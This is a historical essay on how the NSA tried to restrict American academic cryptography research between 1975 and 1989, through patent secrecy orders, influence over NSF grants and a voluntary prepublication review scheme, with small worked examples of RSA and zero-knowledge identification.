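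No judge had reviewed whether a particular order was justified, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking one, so no defendant had challenged the Act on free-speech grounds. A Justice Department witness declined to tell the House committee whether the Act was constitutional. The government later avoided a court test of the Act. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* describes a couple who challenged the Act in 2014 over an order on their aircraft invention. The government lifted the order, then asked the court to dismiss the case because there was no longer anything to dispute.

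The Act also promised inventors "just compensation", a right the House committee called "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the military's patent board had requested. The department denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. One claim led to a special Act of Congress, and the rest were still pending or in court.

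Few people sought compensation because it was hard to get. The Patent Office first had to find the invention patentable. The inventor then had to show how much it would have earned, even though the secrecy order barred showing it to potential buyers. The defence agencies held that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only likely customer and had not used the invention.

David Pelton Moore's case shows how damaging even a short secrecy order could be. In 1955 he applied for a patent on a rubber-based explosive, and he had interested the United Mine Workers, a trade union, in financing its production. A secrecy order arrived in March 1956 and ended the union's interest. The order lasted about a year, and Moore never learned which agency had asked for it. In 1980, aged 102, he was still suing the government over its alleged use of his invention.

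Moore's case also shows that the Act had reached private inventors who had not agreed to secrecy before 1978, contrary to the claim in *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999) that it had reached only government researchers and people who had already agreed to secrecy. In 1978, for the first time, the inventors complained in public and newspapers took up their cases.

### George Davida's cipher device

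George Davida, the Wisconsin computer scientist who doubted that anyone could define the limits of cryptography, had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The NSF had helped pay for the research. He assigned the patent rights to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which manages inventions for the university, and the foundation applied for a patent in October 1977.

On 21 April 1978, the foundation, Davida and one of his graduate students received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It gave no reason, end date or instructions for appealing. Davida first heard about it by telephone, and several students waiting to see him could not avoid overhearing. He did not know who already had the material, because his department might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked and he had put some of the work in a grant proposal. The order required him to name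 the people he had sent the report to, which would involve his colleagues. He also worried that if the material got out, he would have to prove that he had not leaked it.

The order may not have been lawful. Under the Act, when a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency can ask for secrecy. The House committee thought that sending NSF-funded inventions to the defence agencies for review contradicted the Act's plain meaning. But Congress had never settled whether the limited rights an agency gets by funding research count as a property interest.

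The university's chancellor wrote to the NSF's director for help. Before he got an answer, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and within days it had spread across the country. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a one-paragraph notice cancelling it. The next month Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, wrote that the foundation had not used the formal remedies, and he credited the cancellation to the university administration's contacts.

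Inman, the NSA's director, admitted that this order was a mistake. He told Congress that it had been a well-meaning attempt to maintain a limit the field had already passed, and that a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. The House committee did not accept this as an excuse, because the Act made the agency's head responsible.

### The Seattle voice scrambler

At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a scrambler that let people talk by telephone or radio without being overheard. The House committee names three inventors, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, though some accounts list four. The inventors had applied for a patent on 20 October 1977. According to Banisar, Nicolai planned to sell the scrambler for $100.

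Inman made this decision himself, and his staff disagreed about it. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal NSA history. The agency's research staff and its communications security staff, who protected American messages, both thought the invention should not be classified. Howard Rosenblum, who ran the communications security side, pointed out that it used spread spectrum, a known technique for sending a signal over a wide band of radio frequencies. He thought so many unclassified systems already used the technique that it was too late to impose secrecy on that basis alone. The operations staff, who intercepted foreign communications, wanted an order because they considered the invention dangerous. Inman sided with them, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

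He defended that choice to Congress in 1980, saying that his agency had been split and that the Act forced him to decide quickly. His caution made some sense, because the NSA could lift a mistaken order later but could not recall a published patent. A cheap scrambler could also spread widely and make interception harder for the agency. But Rosenblum objected that the technique was already public. If he was right, the order harmed the inventors while keeping very little secret.

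Nicolai told the press that the order appeared to be part of a general NSA plan to limit Americans' privacy, and that the agency had been bugging telephones for years. Inman recalled hearing on the same day from a lawyer asking about the order and from a publicist seeking attention for the invention. He complained that the NSA's interest had become a selling point. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

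Banisar writes that the NSA called both 1978 orders "mistakes", but in his testimony Inman admitted a clear error only in Davida's case. He blamed both orders on "inadequate Government attention" to how the law was applied.

The NSA then changed its procedure. Inman testified that a board of the agency's most senior and experienced employees now had to agree before the agency could seek secrecy for any patent application. The agency also reviewed its old orders and cancelled 62 in one year. By 1980 it had seven left, the six on inventions from the 1930s and one from 1967.

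The new board would probably have caught the Davida order, which had gone out on a middle-level employee's judgment. It might not have stopped the Nicolai order, because senior people had considered that one and disagreed. The board consisted entirely of NSA employees, and other agencies could still request orders without consulting it.

### The Israeli identification scheme

In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on work by three Israeli computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute, Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir. Shamir had co-invented RSA. The three had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing anything that would let someone else impersonate them. A password lacks this protection because whoever checks it can copy it.

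Their method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simplified version with small numbers shows how a bank card could prove itself to a shop:

1. Everyone uses the public number 77. The card holds a secret number, 10. Its owner squares the secret, divides by 77 and publishes the remainder, 23.
2. The card picks a random number, say 20, squares it, divides by 77 and sends the shop the remainder, 15.
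3. The shop chooses at random between two requests. It can ask for the random number itself, or for the random number multiplied by the secret.
4. If the shop asks for the random number, the card sends 20, and the shop checks that 20² leaves a remainder of 15. If it asks for the product, the card sends the remainder of 20 × 10, which is 46. The shop checks that 46² and 15 × 23 leave the same remainder, and both leave 37.

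A forger without the secret can prepare for either request but not both, because anyone who had both answers could work out the secret. The forger therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty. The shop never gets both answers for the same random number, so it learns nothing it could reuse. The real scheme used several secrets and a public number of about 150 digits. Recovering a secret from the published numbers would be about as hard as factoring the public number into its two primes.

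The institute applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives the fullest account of what followed. Because the application mentioned potential military uses, the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. It had six months to impose a secrecy order, and it issued one at the Army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline.

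By then the work was public. The three had spoken about it at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, and presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. The institute had been mailing copies to people who asked. *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* (Outerbridge, 1987) reproduced the August 1986 covering letter from one copy, along with an Associated Press interview in which Shamir said the order had surprised him because he had been born, raised and educated in Israel.

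The order required the inventors to warn every American who had seen the research and to report every foreigner who had. As three Israelis working in Israel, they would have had to report their own colleagues, as well as foreigners in their conference audiences. Shamir had also submitted a paper to a computer science conference to be held in New York that May. He wrote to its programme committee that it now had to destroy its copies, and asked what to do if the order was still in force in May.

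The committee told other researchers, and some of them called the NSA. A reporter from the *New York Times*, which was preparing a front-page story, also called the agency. According to Landau, the order was cancelled within two days of those calls, although Shamir was not officially told for another month and a half. The official reason was that the inventors were not American. Defense Department spokesmen said that the Army would not have asked for the order if its reviewers had known this or that the work was already public.

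The NSA would not comment on its role. Shamir was convinced that it had helped and thanked it in his May talk. Landau found his explanation plausible, since the agency's cryptologists knew about the work and wanted to stay on good terms with academics. She still doubted that the NSA should do all the patent reviews, because although it had apparently argued against an Army order this time, the Army might oppose the NSA in another case.

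### Why publishing was safer than patenting

Inman said that if the inventor in the Davida case had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The order on the Israeli scheme also came only because its inventors sought a patent. They had already described the scheme to audiences on three continents without hearing from the US government.

Davida, who later dissented from the voluntary review of papers, objected to the suggestion that seeking a patent meant putting profit above academic freedom. Most of any profit would have gone to the university, which could spend it on research and depend less on outside funding. If Nicolai and his partners had published without a patent, competitors could have copied the product they hoped to sell. The House committee thought the Act left outside inventors with two bad options. They could publish their ideas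 and give up ownership, or apply for a patent and risk having the government confiscate them.

Controlling patents in particular had some logic. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's secret ship paint without much fear that they could copy it soon, but that they could learn everything from a patent application. The argument works for paint because the recipe is hard to recover from the product. But a good cryptography paper also contains the full method, and a researcher could publish it without asking the Patent Office.

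The Act therefore affected only people who applied for patents. It could delay a commercial device whose makers needed a patent, but it could not stop a researcher from publishing a mathematical idea without seeking one. To influence academics who did that, the NSA had to reach them before they published, and the federal grants many of them depended on offered a possible way.

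## The NSA and the National Science Foundation's grants, 1975 to 1982

The NSF paid for much of the academic research on cryptography. A researcher who had an NSF grant and also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an official in the NSF's computer research division, that only the NSA could legally fund this research. On 13 June 1975, Weingarten asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true and wrote that he would make no new grants in the field until they answered.

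Six days later, the lawyers replied that they had found no such law and that the NSA's own legal office did not know of one either. They thought executive orders might give the NSA exclusive authority over some of the government's own coded communications, but that authority had nothing to do with research grants.

Pierce writes that the NSA tried to stop all NSF grants for cryptology in 1975. The memos he cites record only what one grantee said and do not show that the NSA prompted the grantee to say it. But two NSA officials made a similar claim in person two years later.

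### What the NSA asked for in 1977

On 20 April 1977 Cecil Corry, the NSA's assistant deputy director for communications security, and his colleague David Boak visited Weingarten at the NSF. That date comes from the House Committee on Government Operations, which obtained the two agencies' letters and memos. Wallerstein puts the visit in May, the month Weingarten wrote his record of it.

According to Weingarten, the visitors suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work, and that the NSF was operating outside it. He replied that he had checked two years earlier and that no directive covered research. They dropped the subject, except to remark offhand that they would have to get a law passed. They also complained that an NSF grant was supporting the new journal *Cryptologia*, but the NSF had nothing to do with the journal.

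The NSA officials wanted to "coordinate", though Weingarten noted that they did not define the word very well. He agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but said he could not accept a recommendation against a project without an explanation. The NSF would turn down a proposal only for scientific reasons that it could document.

In the same memo, Weingarten gave his personal view that the NSA was trying to keep control of a field that banks and the mail would soon depend on. He thought the government should give an intelligence agency such a large domestic role only after serious debate at levels far above "peanuts like me". Until then, he wanted the NSF to avoid informal agreements about particular projects or areas of research.

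In his follow-up letter, Corry thanked the NSF for its willingness to cooperate "in considering the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who directed the NSF's Division of Mathematical and Computer Sciences, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. He had agreed only that NSA staff could review the technical quality of proposals, which would also keep the NSA informed.

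Pasta set out these terms in a letter to Corry. Wallerstein dates the letter to November 1980, but the committee's account dates it to 28 November 1977. The NSF would treat any NSA comment as an ordinary review and keep it in the file. Applicants could ask for a word-for-word copy without the reviewer's name. The NSA could therefore object to a proposal only by giving reasons the applicant could read, but its real reasons would often be secret.

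### How the RSA grant got through

The NSA had already discovered another weakness in reviewing proposals, which was that it could miss a threat if the wording was too general. Ronald Rivest, a mathematician at MIT, had received federal money for the work that led to RSA, the first practical public-key system. According to an internal NSA history, the agency had reviewed Rivest's application, but the wording was so general that it "did not spot the threat" and returned the application without comment. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway quotes this history in a passage reproduced in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (ianG, 2015). The Office of Naval Research had also paid for the work, so Inman, the NSA's new director, visited the head of that office to get a commitment to coordinate future proposals with the NSA.

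It is easy to see how a reviewer could miss RSA, because the method is made of old and harmless-looking arithmetic. This is how it works with very small numbers:

1. The person who wants to receive messages picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. They publish 33 along with a second number, 3.
2. They subtract one from each prime and multiply the results, 2 × 10, to get 20. They then find a private number that, multiplied by the published 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.
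3. Someone who wants to send them the number 4 raises it to the 3rd power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. The receiver raises 31 to the 7th power and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper knows 33 and 3 but needs the 7. The obvious way to find it is to factor 33 into 3 and 11, which is trivial. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau describes a version with two primes of about fifty digits each. A computer of the early 1980s could check within fifteen seconds whether a fifty-digit number was prime, but nobody had a feasible way to factor the hundred-digit product.

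Research on how quickly a computer can test for primes, or on how hard factoring is, was also research on how to build or break RSA, whether or not the grant proposal mentioned codes. An NSA reviewer who wanted to block work that might lead to another system like RSA would have had to object to much ordinary number theory.

### Atkinson offers the NSA a grants programme

In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director, went to the NSA for a briefing. The two sides discussed what to do if NSF-funded research began to touch on sensitive areas, but did not find an answer. A few days later Atkinson wrote to Inman, suggesting that the NSA run its own small programme of unclassified university research, costing perhaps $2 million to $3 million. He noted that when an agency with a practical mission supported some area of basic research, the NSF could often cut its own spending there by a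 similar amount.

Inman replied two weeks later that the proposal for the NSA to "assume responsibility for much of that work" was very attractive. He promised that his staff would finish some "homework" on it by mid-October. In late December Atkinson wrote again to ask about their progress. The correspondence given to the House committee ends with that letter, and the planned meetings never took place.

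The committee found nothing in these exchanges to suggest that the NSF was willing to give up supporting public cryptography. That seems a little generous to Atkinson. He had not offered to hand over the field, but he had told Inman that NSF support "would undoubtedly be shifted" if the NSA paid for the work that interested it. This was normal practice between federal agencies and would usually have caused little trouble, but the NSA had reasons to keep the results secret.

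### The Adleman and Rivest proposals

The arrangement got its first real test in July and August 1980, when Inman wrote to the NSF about two proposals it had sent the NSA for review. One came from Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at MIT and the University of Southern California, and the other from Rivest, with whom he had co-invented RSA. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that the probable results would seriously harm national security if published openly. The agency proposed that the two researchers contact it about funding.

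On 14 August Bruce Barnes of the NSF telephoned Adleman, whose budget the NSF had already renegotiated, to say it would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes said it was an "interagency matter". The NSF would still pay for his work on chip design and on how hard various number theory problems are for a computer, but not for work on cryptography or related problems. Gina Kolata reported in *Science* that this was apparently the first time the NSF had refused a researcher money for reasons unrelated to merit.

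The NSF's choice of what to fund was also odd. RSA rests on number theory, so the work the NSF would still fund could have mattered to codebreakers as much as the work it refused.

Inman called Adleman the next day and offered to have the NSA fund the research. Adleman told Kolata that he would not take NSA money "in the present climate", that he had applied to the NSF, not the NSA, and that he did not know what terms might come with the grant. He thought the NSA might cut off his funds if he refused to let it classify his results, and that he would have no due process. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

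Inman gave *Science* a milder explanation than the one in his letters, saying that the NSA was ready to start funding cryptography research and that these two proposals had looked like good ones to begin with. Both explanations may have been true. But Adleman was asking the right question, because an agency that expected the results to be dangerous if published was unlikely to pay for the research and then let it appear unchanged.

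Rivest's case was less urgent because he had mistakenly applied to renew his grant a year early. Barnes told him that the NSA might contact him, but it had not done so by late August. Rivest was more worried about Adleman's work, which he described as basic research into what makes a computation hard or easy. If that counted as cryptography, much of theoretical computer science might too.

The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page on 27 August. Donald Langenberg, who had become the NSF's acting director that summer after Atkinson resigned, told *Science* that the NSF was still working out a policy.

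### The House committee's finding

The House committee approved its report on 2 December 1980, while the NSF was still deciding about Adleman. The committee found "no law, policy or regulation" to support the NSA's claims of authority over public cryptography research. It did not try to determine whether the NSA had exaggerated its authority as a matter of policy or individual employees had done so on their own.

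This settled the question Weingarten had asked in 1975 and showed that the NSF's lawyers had been right. But the NSA had still been able to affect Adleman's grant without legal authority, because the NSF hesitated.

### The 60-day clause

Langenberg set out the NSF's policy in a letter to *Science* and *Nature* on 6 November 1980. The NSF would keep funding cryptography, coordinate with the NSA, and encourage the NSA to start its own programme of basic research. It would also make sure that its grantees reported anything that might need to be classified. Langenberg described the policy as long-standing, but the Christian Science Monitor's *A threat to US research freedom?* replied that this would be news to many scientists, who had thought of the NSF as a civilian agency free of secrecy restrictions.

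The NSF based the reporting rule on President Carter's 1978 executive order on classified information, which had taken away the NSF's power to classify. Under the order, if an "employee or contractor" of an agency without that power produced information that seemed to need classification, the agency had to send it to one that could classify it, which then had 30 days to decide. The House committee doubted that this requirement applied to the NSF's grants. The NSF's own rules mentioned only information that its employees developed, and the order prohibited classifying basic research not clearly related to national security.

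The NSF approved Adleman's proposal on 9 December 1980, with a clause in the award letter that imposed several duties:

- He had to notify the NSF immediately of anything developed under the grant that might require classification.
- Before publishing or circulating potentially classifiable results, he had to give the NSF the option to review them.
- He had to hold back publication during the review, provided the government finished it within 60 days of the NSF receiving the material.
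- If the government classified the results, he had to help secure all the related notes and papers.

The NSF added in the clause that it expected classification only "in very rare instances". The deadline also gave Adleman some protection, because he no longer had to wait if the government missed it. The State Department's arms export licensing had no comparable limit.

Even so, the clause made a university researcher promise in advance to delay publishing unclassified work while officials decided whether it should be secret, which the NSA had failed to achieve through export law. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion against such restraints did not cover government-funded work. The clause also relied on Adleman to recognise a sensitive result, although the NSA would not tell outsiders which results it considered sensitive.

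MIT objected that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptography research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent such papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated different wording, and the NSF awarded Rivest's grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters. A less prominent researcher who needed the money and lacked MIT's bargaining power might have accepted the original clause.

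In April 1982 President Reagan replaced Carter's order with Executive Order 12356. Under the new order, any "employee, contractor, licensee, or grantee" who produced information "believed by that person to require classification" had to protect it. This removed the doubt about whether grantees were included, but left the first judgment to them. Mathematicians had no duty under this provision unless they suspected a theorem was harmful, in which case they were supposed to keep it secret even before any official had looked at it.

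### Why money was quieter than law, and what it could not reach

A secrecy order or an export prosecution leaves a document that a newspaper can print and a lawyer can challenge, but a grant refusal may not. Researchers have no right to a grant, and most who are turned down never learn exactly why. Adleman's case became public because Barnes admitted that another agency was involved and Adleman then talked to a reporter.

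Boak, one of the two officials who had visited Weingarten, discussed this in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a classified lecture series for newcomers to the NSA's communications security work. In a passage that ianG quotes, Boak wrote that the government paid for most serious unclassified academic research in cryptography. He called this a "wedge" that nobody had yet used with much force, because the officials who ran the grants came mostly from universities and believed in academic freedom.

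The record supports him. Weingarten and Pasta refused to let the NSA veto proposals in secret, and the NSF eventually funded both Adleman and Rivest. Pierce's conclusion that the NSA had acquired control of the NSF's cryptology funding therefore goes too far, although Adleman could reasonably have believed it for four months in 1980. The protection depended on the individual officials at the NSF. Rogaway writes that the NSA tried to block his own NSF award in 1996, and that he found out only because the programme manager refused the request and was annoyed enough to tell him.

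A committee of scientists advising the NSF called for a "clean separation" between funding research and handling national security, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. In its July 1981 report, which Landau describes, the committee also worried that the NSF's tight budget would let the NSA dominate the field, and recommended that the Commerce Department fund cryptography too.

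That did not happen quickly. The NSA made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year and had funded four grants by the time Landau wrote, about two years after the dispute. Cryptology proposals to the NSF had risen by ten percent, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science. This suggests that researchers had not left the subject, though the count does not measure whether they had begun to avoid certain questions within it. The worry about military money has more support over a longer period. Rogaway examined papers at the main American cryptography conference that acknowledged outside US funding, and found that the share naming the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, rose from under 15 percent in 2000–2010 to 65 percent in 2012–2015.

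The Defense Department had more control over research it funded itself. Stephen Bryen, a department official, said on The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) that if voluntary restraint failed, the department might have to reconsider how it managed its contracts with universities. He thought the department was unlikely to bring the work inside the Pentagon.

The NSA could not use either agency's grants to control researchers who did not take them. Companies such as IBM could pay for their own cryptography research, and foreign mathematicians could get funding from their own governments and universities. Even with a grantee, the NSA had to guess from a proposal what the research would find, and it had guessed wrong about RSA. If a researcher had already finished a paper and the grant had no clause like Adleman's, the NSA could use the grant system only to ask to see the paper.

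## The voluntary review of papers: its rules, its dissenter and its record

By the autumn of 1978 the Meyer letter and the two patent secrecy orders had put the NSA in the newspapers, and the agency had said almost nothing in its own defence. Bobby Inman, its director, decided to argue its case in public. That October Deborah Shapley interviewed him for an article in *Science* headlined "Intelligence Agency Chief Seeks 'Dialogue' with Academics". In a speech to an association of military communications specialists early in 1979, he warned of "a very real and critical danger" that unrestrained public discussion of codes would seriously damage the government's ability to read foreign signals and protect its own secrets. *Cryptologia*, the journal whose funding NSA officials had complained about in 1977, reprinted the speech that July.

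Inman wanted more than the word "dialogue" suggests. Pierce cites both the interview and the speech as evidence that the NSA was seeking a uniform system of review before publication.

David Boak's classified NSA lectures of July 1981 help explain why Inman was talking to academics instead of taking them to court. Boak told newcomers that the government's leverage over academic research was "rather limited". He said the agency had made half-hearted attempts to compare codes with nuclear weapons, but the public saw no similar danger in codes. He expected the outcome to depend more on the goodwill of influential academics than on laws or money, and thought university governing bodies would be more sympathetic than "young Turk" professors. He worried less about companies, because export controls already covered their equipment and they rarely wanted to publish the codebreaking side of their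 research in detail.

### Nine members and a working hypothesis

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with funding from the NSF. Eight of the nine members came from academia, most of them mathematicians and computer scientists. One of the computer scientists, George Davida, had received a secrecy order on his cipher device two years earlier. The ninth member was Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel.

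The group did not seek security clearances for its members, so probably only Schwartz, of the nine, had seen the evidence for the danger the academics were discussing. According to Wallerstein, the group at first did not want national security to limit the options it considered, but eventually accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis.

This was an odd basis for a policy, since the members could not test the hypothesis, but the alternatives also had problems. Denying that the danger existed would have been a guess, and it would have given the NSA little reason to keep talking. With clearances, the members might have seen the cases of damage that Inman said he had shown to the House intelligence committee. But they could not have described those cases to anyone, so their colleagues would have had to take the group's word instead of Inman's.

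### The law the NSA proposed

The NSA wanted Congress to replace ITAR's uncertain authority over cryptography papers with a clearer law. It outlined two options to the group, one relying on review before publication, presumably by the NSA, and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Pierce found that either law would make it a crime to publish an article on cryptography without first getting a licence from the NSA.

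Both versions covered a core of information that the NSA did not define. They would have restricted anything "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". That is a low bar, because the impact would be discernible if a new cipher meant the agency's analysts needed an extra month to read one embassy's messages. Read that way, the law could have covered Diffie and Hellman's paper, RSA and much of the work that followed.

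The proposals mentioned some form of judicial review, which ITAR lacked. This partly met the Justice Department's 1978 objections, but the department had also wanted precise guidelines, and the NSA left its proposed core undefined.

The group considered requiring researchers to submit every paper on cryptography, with the NSA deciding what counted as cryptography. It rejected this mainly because its members did not think they had been able to assess how much secrecy was needed, and because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The first reason seems right, since an untested claim that secrecy is needed may justify asking researchers to cooperate but is a poor reason to threaten them with prison.

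The second reason is harder to judge, because the NSA was also applying pressure. Landau reports that the agency preferred a voluntary agreement but made clear it was considering asking Congress for compulsory powers. It cited arms export law and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents, although in Landau's view neither covered the release of private research within the United States. Researchers may therefore have cooperated because they accepted the NSA's argument, or because they feared what Congress would do if they refused.

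Voluntary censorship had a mixed history in the United States. Pierce describes three attempts:

- **The First World War.** The government asked reporters to follow its rules on military information. The scheme largely failed, because the information appeared in publications that were not taking part.
- **1954.** The Commerce Department set up an office to discourage businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad. Businesses disliked it, and it achieved little.
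- **The Second World War.** The Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that identified the types of military information that might help the enemy. Compliance was generally good.

The war must have helped in the third case. But editors also knew what to leave out, whereas the NSA had refused to tell Hellman which topics to avoid, even when he asked.

### One paper's path through the review

On 5 January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial of voluntary review. The review was meant for cases like that of a mathematician who finds a fast way to break a family of cipher machines but does not know that several foreign ministries use them.

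1. **Invitation.** The NSA consults the relevant professional societies, decides which areas of research it wants to see, and invites authors to send it their papers. Ruth sees the notice and decides that her paper qualifies.
2. **Submission.** She sends the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The journal's referees check her mathematics while the NSA looks for possible harm, so the review need not delay her.
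3. **Reply.** The NSA is supposed to return the manuscript promptly. It can propose changes, deletions or a delay, and it must explain them "to the extent feasible". It asks Ruth to remove the section that contains her attack. It cannot tell her that it already uses the same attack on six embassies, so it says little more than that publication would harm national security.
4. **Appeal.** Ruth disagrees and asks for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two of the members, and the President's science adviser appoints the other three. They have high-level security clearances, so the agency can tell them about the embassies.
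5. **Advice.** The committee gives its opinion, which neither Ruth nor the NSA has to follow.
6. **Decision.** Ruth can remove the section, negotiate a smaller change or publish the paper as she wrote it. The journal can print it whatever the NSA thinks.

This description follows Wallerstein's account, but the details about the clearances and the NSA's freedom to disregard the committee come from Landau. Landau describes the appeal slightly differently, saying that the NSA would consult the committee before trying to delete anything, without waiting for the author to complain.

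The committee was the best idea in the scheme, because it let somebody outside the NSA hear the secret reason and judge whether it was sound. The director's two appointees could not outvote the other three members. But executive branch officials chose all five, and a presidential science adviser had kept the Justice Department's opinion on ITAR confidential. Ruth would also have to accept that the committee had heard a reason she could not hear.

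A researcher who submitted a paper for review was not quite as free to ignore the NSA as the rules suggested. If the NSA objected, she would have written notice from a government agency that her result was dangerous. If she then described the result at a seminar attended by a foreign student before the paper was published, a prosecutor could more easily argue that she had knowingly broken the export rules. If she had a government grant, the notice might also give her reason to believe that her work required classification, and President Reagan's 1982 order would then require her to protect it. Both risks were hypothetical, but a careful university lawyer would have mentioned them.

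The NSA also risked revealing sensitive information through its objections. By objecting to Ruth's paper, the agency would tell her, though she had no clearance, that her attack probably worked on something important. If it objected to enough papers, researchers could compare notes and start to compile the list of sensitive topics that the agency had refused to give Hellman.

### Davida's dissent

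Every member of the group accepted the proposal except Davida. He wrote a minority report, "The Case Against Restraints on Non-governmental Research in Cryptography", which opposed voluntary restraints as well as compulsory ones.

**Nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems.** The majority let the NSA choose the areas for review after it consulted the professional societies. That consultation gave mathematicians a say in where to draw the line, but it didn't show that anyone could draw it. Boak conceded in his lectures that it was difficult to tell "crypto-mathematics" from other mathematics, especially from research on which problems are hard for computers to solve.

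Without a general definition, a mathematician with a theorem about prime numbers would have to guess whether to send it to the NSA. A defender of the scheme could reply that reviewers do not need a definition, because they can judge each paper as it comes in if they know which ciphers foreign governments use. That would help only with the papers the NSA received.

**The NSA's attempt to control publication was legally doubtful.** Davida cited the Justice Department's 1978 opinion. This was a strong objection to the NSA's proposed law and to using ITAR against papers, but the majority had already rejected both. It was much weaker against the voluntary scheme the group adopted, because the government does not need a statute to ask for cooperation, though the objection regains some force if the request comes with a threat.

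**Voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.** Davida also feared that the NSA would use the group's report to argue that government controls were necessary. The majority had accepted the need for secrecy only as a working hypothesis, but an official quoting the report to Congress might leave that out. The scheme's protections against this were its two-year limit and the right to refuse.

The two-year limit had little effect, but no law requiring review followed. Even so, Davida's fear was reasonable in 1981. Pierce cites James Bamford, a journalist who wrote *The Puzzle Palace*, a 1982 book on the NSA, for the claim that the agency threatened to enforce restrictive laws when researchers did not cooperate.

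**Davida argued that open research did far more good than harm.** He thought that withholding results would seriously affect the direction and quality of research, and that the lack of secure encryption in business endangered the country more than anything foreign governments might learn from American journals. The majority had not claimed that the benefits of secrecy outweighed its harms, since it could not see the evidence that publication was harmful. Davida could not see that evidence either. He had good grounds for saying that the benefits of open research were large, but much weaker grounds for saying that they far outweighed a danger whose size he did not know.

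Davida said the NSA should "stay ahead of others", which he called the old-fashioned way for the agency to do its job. This is good advice for protecting American messages, because an agency that is ahead of the journals can replace its ciphers before outsiders learn how to break them. But being ahead may not be enough for codebreaking. If a foreign ministry adopts a cipher that nobody can break, the NSA can't read its messages, however good its mathematicians are.

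The scientists who advised the NSF on mathematics and computing also attacked the scheme. In a July 1981 report quoted by Landau, they called it "unnecessary, unprecedented", and likely to damage the ability and willingness of American scientists to stay at the forefront of the field. They thought cryptography was no more dangerous than many other areas of basic research, and that it stood out because a single government agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

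The Christian Science Monitor reported in June 1981 that these advisers had suggested an alternative. Researchers would only tell the NSA what their papers contained, and the agency would have to take legal action to stop publication.

Under either plan, the NSA would learn what a paper contained. But under the advisers' plan, the author did not have to wait for approval or respond to requests, and the agency had to justify itself to a court. The agency's legal position was so weak that nearly every paper would probably have been published.

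### Forty-six papers, and a scheme that researchers ignored

The NSA's next director, Lincoln Faurer, set out the review's procedures only in April 1982, fifteen months after the group's vote, in a letter to the American Mathematical Society. The society decided to publicise the NSA's requests for papers without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading professional body in computer science, encouraged authors to send their papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had.

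Wallerstein reported in 1982 that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA decided that two of them had implications for national security, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing about two years after the group made its recommendations, counts 35 papers and says the agency suggested "minor changes" in two. The later account oddly has the lower total, but Landau may have used an older count. On either figure, the NSA raised concerns about roughly one paper in twenty.

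Bamford's verdict, which Pierce repeats, was that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Pierce himself wrote in 1984 that it had failed.

The 46 papers the NSA received in 1981 and 1982 seem like a lot for a scheme that people were ignoring. According to Wallerstein, cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the NSA may have received a quarter or more of the field's papers from those two years.

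But a few institutions, rather than a quarter of the researchers, could have supplied most of the 46 papers. MIT, where RSA was invented, routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography research. If a few other institutions did the same, the typical researcher could have sent nothing, and Bamford's claim about most individuals and Wallerstein's about the total could both be right.

Bamford may also have judged too early. His book came out in 1982, when Faurer was still explaining the procedures to the mathematicians. Pierce had two more years to observe the scheme, but he cites only Bamford for the claim that researchers had ignored it, so he adds little independent evidence. He does show that people were unhappy. A subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors protested against the review and other government restrictions, and one cryptography researcher turned down an NSF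 grant because he feared the NSA would control his work. These objections don't show how many authors submitted their papers for review.

The low number of objections is also weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only submitted papers, and authors who expected trouble could skip the review. The NSA might also have let a worrying paper through because an objection would have confirmed that the result was important.

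The pattern had changed little by 1989. In the *New York Times* article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Markoff (1989) reported that, according to an NSA spokeswoman, the agency approved about 93 percent of the academic and corporate papers it received. Many universities and corporate research departments were cooperating, while some mathematicians still refused on principle.

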